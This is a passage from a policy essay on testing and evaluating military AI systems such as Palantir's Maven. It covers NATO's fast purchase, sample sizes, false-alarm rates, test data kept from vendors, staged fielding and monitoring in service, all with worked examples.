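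### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO finalised its own contract with Palantir on 25 March 2025. The software, MSS NATO, is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, a statement by NCIA, the NATO agency that bought the software, says the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst calls this speed "insane by defence standards", because military software usually takes years to buy and certify and is often out of date when it arrives.

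The purchase was quick partly because NATO considered only one supplier. A SHAPE representative told the defence publisher Janes that the allies had agreed to a sole-source purchase, and that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". SHAPE's chief of staff, General Markus Laubenthal, said that Maven would help the alliance use complex data and decide faster. NATO also wanted a platform that it could add new AI models to later. These are sensible reasons to want such software, but none of them measures how often it is right.

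No NATO evaluation of Maven appears to be public, from before or after the purchase. In April 2025, about a month after the contract, an official told Janes that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at one of its events. Once the software was running at two headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He was probably describing Maven's possibilities rather than expressing doubts about its accuracy, but the remark suggests that NATO bought Maven expecting to learn later much of what it could do.

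Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a digest of a Euronews report, reports that the Maven deal was worth €480 million and that the system reached full operating capability in June 2026. This milestone normally means that users have the equipment, training and support they need, and it doesn't require a published detection rate.

#### How much nine users prove

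The experience of nine countries could be excellent evidence if each had tested Maven separately. Suppose 90% of good systems and 30% of bad ones would pass a careful national trial, and a buyer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad. One pass raises the chance that the system is good to 75%, and nine independent passes raise it to more than 99.9%. But if one country ran a trial and the other eight followed its decision, the nine adoptions provide no more evidence than that one trial, and the chance is still 75%.

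SHAPE has not said how many of the nine ran trials. Some had used Maven in real operations, which gave them more evidence than copying a neighbour would, although operations rarely reveal the objects that software missed. NATO's purchase now gives other countries a further reason to buy. In November 2026, Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million. Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026) reported the contract and specialists' objections. About a week later, the same paper ran *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). The Polish ministry can't have learned much from using the software under such a new contract. It may have learned more beforehand, as Jones (2026), in *Poland strikes deal with US tech firm for military AI tool*, dates the talks to 2023.

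France and Germany stayed out, and France built its own system, Arcadia. A country that builds its own software can inspect all of it, but it has to do its own testing and cannot draw on the experience of Maven's many users.

### Relying on American tests

NATO probably knows more about Maven than it has published. NATO's top commander is an American general who also leads US forces in Europe, and American officers there had been using Maven to help Ukraine since 2022. Those officers could tell colleagues at SHAPE where Maven was weak, but such informal warnings may not reach a Dutch or Polish analyst who lacks the right clearance.

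American results are most useful to an ally that has the same sensors, targets and terrain. RBC-Ukraine's *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* (2026) reported in July that NATO was introducing Maven to watch Russian forces near its eastern flank. American data should help there because the Pentagon's vendors retrained their models on Russian tanks and snow after the failures of 2022, although results from Iran would be less useful.

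An ally needs enough detail about a test result to adapt it to its own conditions. Suppose the software finds 90% of vehicles in desert and 40% in forest, and the Americans test it on images with 80% of the vehicles in desert. The overall detection rate is 80%. If 80% of the vehicles an ally needs to find are in forest, it should expect to detect only 50%. The ally can work this out without seeing the images, but only if the Americans share the two separate rates as well as the overall figure. The separate rates are sensitive too, since an enemy who learned them would hide in the forest, but allies already exchange secrets of this kind.

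For an American test result to apply, the software also has to be the same. NATO runs its own version of Maven, with its own data and possibly different models. The Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems, so an American report from early 2026 on Maven's language features may describe a product the Pentagon no longer uses. JSP 936 requires British teams to analyse any difference between the setting where a system was tested and the one where it will be used. A British team could therefore use an American score as only part of its argument.

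An ally can fill some of the gap cheaply by testing the software itself. If it hid 400 of its vehicles across the terrain it cares about and counted how many the software found, it would know the detection rate to within about five percentage points. It would need the right to run the test and share the result with its own users, and that right is easiest to obtain before signing the contract.

European debate has focused more on control. In October 2026, after Ukraine accused Washington of slowing an American satellite service, Mosley said that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa* that the German armed forces do not use the software despite that assurance. Control matters because an ally could lose updates in a dispute even if nobody can shut the system down. But control does not prevent errors, such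 as mistaking a school for a barracks. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British trade body techUK, argues that sovereignty also means being able to verify independently what a system does.

### Learning from rules and learning from use

A British team that follows JSP 936 finds gaps in its knowledge of an AI system before anyone tests it. If a vendor can't say where its training images came from, the team has to record the gap, and a named official has to accept the risk. But the team may still not get an answer, and because no case has been published, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether officials have ever refused to accept a risk.

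NATO's staff have learned things through practice, such as which data the headquarters can combine and how officers from different countries work on one map. In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs major NATO exercises from Norway, trained some of its staff on Maven to bring the software into those exercises. Exercise planners could count how often a headquarters using Maven missed the imaginary enemy or reacted to something that wasn't there, and run the same scenario without Maven for comparison. Because these exercises mostly take place on computers, they would test the staff and the map far better than the software's ability to recognise a real tank.

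## What an evaluation must show to change a decision

NATO could run such exercises to learn how often Maven misleads a headquarters. Even a careful evaluation is useful to decision-makers only if its result could change what they do. In this case, that could mean restricting the software, retraining staff or demanding a better version from Palantir.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a commander must decide whether to field a new model that finds missile launchers in aerial images. If the model is good, fielding it gains 10 units of military benefit. If it is bad, fielding it loses 30, because crews chase false alarms while real launchers escape. The commander thinks there is a 70% chance the model is good. Fielding it untested is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. Declining is worth 0, so without a test the commander should decline, even though the model is probably good.

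With a perfect test, the commander would field the model only if it was good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If a test is right only 80% of the time, for good and bad models alike, the commander has a 56% chance of fielding a good model (0.7 × 0.8) and a 6% chance of fielding a bad one (0.3 × 0.2). That test is worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 3.8, still more than half the value of a perfect one. A test that was right less than about 56% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a pass would not justify fielding the model.

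If superiors have already ordered the commander to field the model, the expected result is −2 whatever the testers find. Even a perfect test is then worth nothing for that decision, though it might still help the commander decide how to train the crews.

High confidence, like an order, can prevent a test from changing a decision. A commander who was 95% sure that the model was good would expect to gain 8 by fielding it untested. If the model then failed the 80% test, the chance that it was good would drop only to about 83%, which still justifies fielding it. Only a test that was right more than about 86% of the time could change this commander's decision. Ignoring the 80% test is reasonable if the commander's confidence comes from earlier trials, but not if it comes from a sales demonstration.

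### How many trials are enough

A model that makes no errors in 300 trials may still have an error rate of almost 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no errors, they can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials. A single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further errors, to support the 1% claim.

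Comparing two success rates requires a different calculation. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, the number of trials needed in each group is about

[1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so testers would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the two rates were equal. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference that is real. Testers need about 54 trials per group to tell 60% from 84%, the rates reported for Maven and for human analysts in 2024, and about 1,450 per group to tell 80% from 84%. A buyer who can find a large weakness in an afternoon will therefore need longer to confirm a small improvement.

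These formulas assume independent trials, so 54 video frames of the same launcher on the same morning should be counted as closer to one trial than to 54.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain a real launcher. A model with an 84% detection rate finds 42 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 images, that adds about 47 false alarms. Its precision is 42 out of about 89, or 47%, so more than half of its alerts are wrong.

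A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the model found all 50 launchers, its precision would rise only to 51%. To reach 90% precision, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

Testers can measure the detection rate with fewer images by using a balanced set, in which half the images contain a launcher. Precision on such a set is far higher than it would be in realistic conditions, so they have to recalculate it for those conditions.

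Some developers combine the detection rate and precision into a single figure, the F1 score. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing warns that this treats the two as equally important, which they rarely are in a real mission. The launcher model's F1 score is about 60%. A model with the two rates reversed, 47% detection and 84% precision, would get the same score but miss more than half of the launchers. Requirements should therefore set a minimum for each rate.

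### Conditions like those of the mission

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right only about 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried that it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data.

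Simpson gave no sample size, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, his account doesn't show which change caused the failure. But the gap between 90% and 25% is far too big for differing definitions to explain, and the Air Force found it while testing an experimental program rather than in combat.

The false confidence could have let errors bypass a common safeguard. Many systems attach a confidence score to each detection, and a unit might save time by sending only low-scoring detections to an analyst. If this program had given 200 detections a score of 90%, about 180 should have been correct. With a true rate of 25%, only 50 would have been, and no analyst would have reviewed the 150 errors. Testers should group detections by confidence score and check what share of each group is correct.

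Testers should also test each combination of expected conditions separately. Two viewing angles, three kinds of terrain, and day and night make 12 combinations. At 54 images per combination, testers would need 648 images. Images of enemy missiles from unusual angles are hard to get, so developers increasingly use synthetic ones, generated from real pictures. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing allows synthetic images in tests but requires the test plan to identify them. Testers should report results on real images separately, since a synthetic image may lack the feature that causes the model to make errors.

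No list of conditions will be complete. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes it as "a certainty" that models in use will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. The manual therefore calls for independent test data that includes unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs as well as ordinary ones. A model that marks an unfamiliar image as uncertain is much safer than one that labels it a launcher with high confidence.

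### Data the vendor has never seen

Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly, but 30% of the test questions were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. The buyer can't tell from the score that the model gets only 60% of new questions right, which is why the White House budget office's memo on buying AI recommends evaluation data that the vendor can't access.

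The manual says independent test data must have "no common instance" with the data developers used. Read literally, this would allow testing on the next frame of a video used in development, even though both frames show the same scene. A stricter rule would withhold all data from certain flights or locations from developers. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test and training data are, which would reveal a test set made of near-copies.

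Secret test data can become less reliable with repeated use, too. If a poor model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and its vendor submits 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, if the results are independent. The buyer can limit the number of attempts or use new questions for the final one.

#### The NIST platform

In July 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for this kind of testing. An organisation supplies a private dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment as a neutral third party and scores them all in the same way (NIST, 2026). It plans to publish each model's name and score, with the uncertainty in the result.

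Participation is voluntary, and the platform is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually but has set no firm dates for the later phases.

A defence ministry could benefit from the method even if none of these tasks resembles its own. For example, the Pentagon might supply maintenance forms and ask which model extracts part numbers most accurately. It would get comparable results without building a platform. NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't secret, so classified target images would need a separate facility. Public scores could also reveal weaknesses to an enemy.

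NIST warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. The Army would learn almost nothing about a system's ability to find launchers from a high score in genomics. NIST is also working on guidance for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft NIST released in August as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's aims.

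### A fair comparison with people

Users will compare an AI system with whatever they had before, as the National Academies committee pointed out, so testers need to make that comparison first. DASH-3, an Air Force experiment in Las Vegas in autumn 2025, shows how hard it is to make the comparison fair. American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools from six companies planned responses to problems such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

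The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

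The material was new to the software as well, so the result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can process unfamiliar information faster than a stressed person, but weak evidence that it would beat experienced planners using their own systems. The published comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. If the Air Force picked the best of several tools, it should have compared that tool with the best of several human teams, or tested it again on new problems.

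### Operators and software together

Suppose an analyst alone finds 84% of launchers and the software alone finds 60%. If the analyst searches every image and also looks at the software's marks, and the two miss launchers independently, together they miss 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% and find almost 94%. If the analyst looks only at images the software has marked, the pair can't find more than 60%, which is worse than the analyst alone. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so only a test of the pair can show which result to expect.

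This matters more when software produces options faster than people can check them. In the previous DASH experiment, two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 options per problem. A planner who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to check the options for one problem. The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it made subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, which take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

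Testers could measure this kind of checking by hiding 50 wrong labels among 500 correct ones and counting how many the operators catch, first with two minutes per image and then with 20 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry similarly want experiments that measure operators' scrutiny at the pace of real operations. If operators caught 45 of the errors at the slower pace and 15 at the faster one, a commander would know that working faster let 30 more errors through.

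### A new test for each version

A score applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In the earlier DASH experiment, the Air Force estimated that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. A change that small could presumably also make a system much worse.

A higher total score can hide new errors. Suppose an old version of a system answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly, and a new version fixes 40 of the old errors but makes 30 new ones. The new version answers 410 correctly, a gain of two percentage points, but it fails on 30 questions that operators had learned to trust the system with. Testers should therefore compare the versions question by question and warn users about the new errors.

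Much of this work can be automated, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to automate as much as possible. Tests with operators take longer, so a ministry could run the automated tests on every version and repeat the operator tests when a version changes how people use the system or behaves differently in the automated tests.

### Who runs the test and who can stop the system

A vendor has good reason to make its own test easy, and it can do so without lying by choosing familiar terrain and clear weather. Suppose 95% of good models pass the vendor's test, but so do 60% of bad ones. In the commander's case, the test would be worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.60 × 30 = 1.25, about a third of the value of the impartial 80% test. If 80% of bad models passed, it would be worth nothing, because a sensible commander would decline even after a pass.

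Government testers can have the same problem if their promotion depends on fielding the system. The people who choose the test data and report the result should not be worse off for reporting a failure. They may still need the vendor's engineers to run the model and explain odd results.

The pass mark should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Because a bad launcher model does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the commander should field the model only if it has more than a 75% chance of being good. For a real system, officials would have to decide how many missed launchers and false alarms they could tolerate. They should write these numbers down before the test, since they may be tempted to accept 76% as close enough to 80% once the money is spent. The Israeli officers who described Lavender's sample check, for instance, did not mention any pass mark set before the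 count.

Chance also affects whether a model passes a test. Suppose a model must find at least 160 of 200 launchers, or 80%. A model with a true detection rate of 75% will still pass about 6% of the time, while one with a true rate of 85% will pass about 98% of the time. A model whose true rate is exactly 80% will pass slightly more than half the time. If officials want to be sure that a model's true rate exceeds 80%, they have to demand a higher score or use more images.

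Someone also needs the authority to refuse the system if it fails the test, and to withdraw it later. Otherwise, the test is as unlikely to change the decision as one run after superiors have ordered fielding. That person should be able to grant an exception, because a flawed model may be better than nothing in an emergency, but should have to record the reason and the expected error rate.

### Whether these standards are too slow

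Pentagon leaders would object that such testing takes too long. Hegseth has said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He is right that delay does harm, and the commander's calculation can include it. If each month of waiting reduces a test's value by 1 unit, a perfect test that takes six months is worth 7 − 6 = 1. The 80% test is worth 3.8 − 1 = 2.8 if it takes a month. A quick, imperfect test can therefore be better than a slow, thorough one, and both are better than fielding the model untested.

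For some uses, waiting for a test makes no sense. If a bad model would lose only 5 units instead of 30, perhaps because it drafts letters that someone will read anyway, fielding it untested has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 units. Even if it failed the 80% test, fielding it would be slightly better than declining it. The ministry should release it immediately and keep its testers for more dangerous uses. The ministry can also limit a model to conditions that testers have already covered, such as desert in daylight, while they test the rest.

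#### Fielding in stages

Giving the launcher model to one unit in 20 would reduce the possible gain to 0.5 and the possible loss to 1.5, if both are proportional to the number of users. The average loss would be only 0.1, and the ministry would get a test under real conditions. But the unit has to check the outputs and record errors, or the ministry will learn only that people used the model.

The ministry could require evidence before each expansion of a model's use, such as 300 checked outputs without a serious error before giving it to a brigade and 3,000 before giving it to the whole army. This would fit the January AI strategy, in which the Department of War made continuous field experiments its measure of success and told the CDAO to set criteria for "robust experimentation".

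Some uses are dangerous even with few users, since a single unit can strike the wrong building. For targeting, the first stage could be a silent trial, in which the software runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. Analysts would later compare the software's choices with their own and investigate the differences.

#### Monitoring in service

Once a system is in use, specialists can check a random sample of its outputs. If they check 200 a week, they should find about four errors when the error rate is 2% and about 12 if it rises to 6%. An alarm set at nine errors would go off by mistake about one week in 50, but would have about an 85% chance of catching that rise in its first week.

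The Department of Defense guidebook describes a faster but less direct method, which compares recent inputs with the data that developers used to build and test the model. If a model trained on desert images receives pictures of snow, software can raise a warning before anyone knows whether the model's answers are wrong. Some makers of self-driving cars save data when the driver and the software disagree. A military system could do the same when an analyst overrules it, but would still need the random sample to find errors that the analyst accepted.

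Monitoring also has to lead to action. The Department of Defense manual calls for alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. The White House's June memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose models the Pentagon already uses (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

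Monitoring works best when users can correct mistakes, as when a clerk rewrites a bad letter or a mechanic returns the wrong part. Nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building, so a targeting model needs to meet its pass mark before anyone acts on its recommendations.
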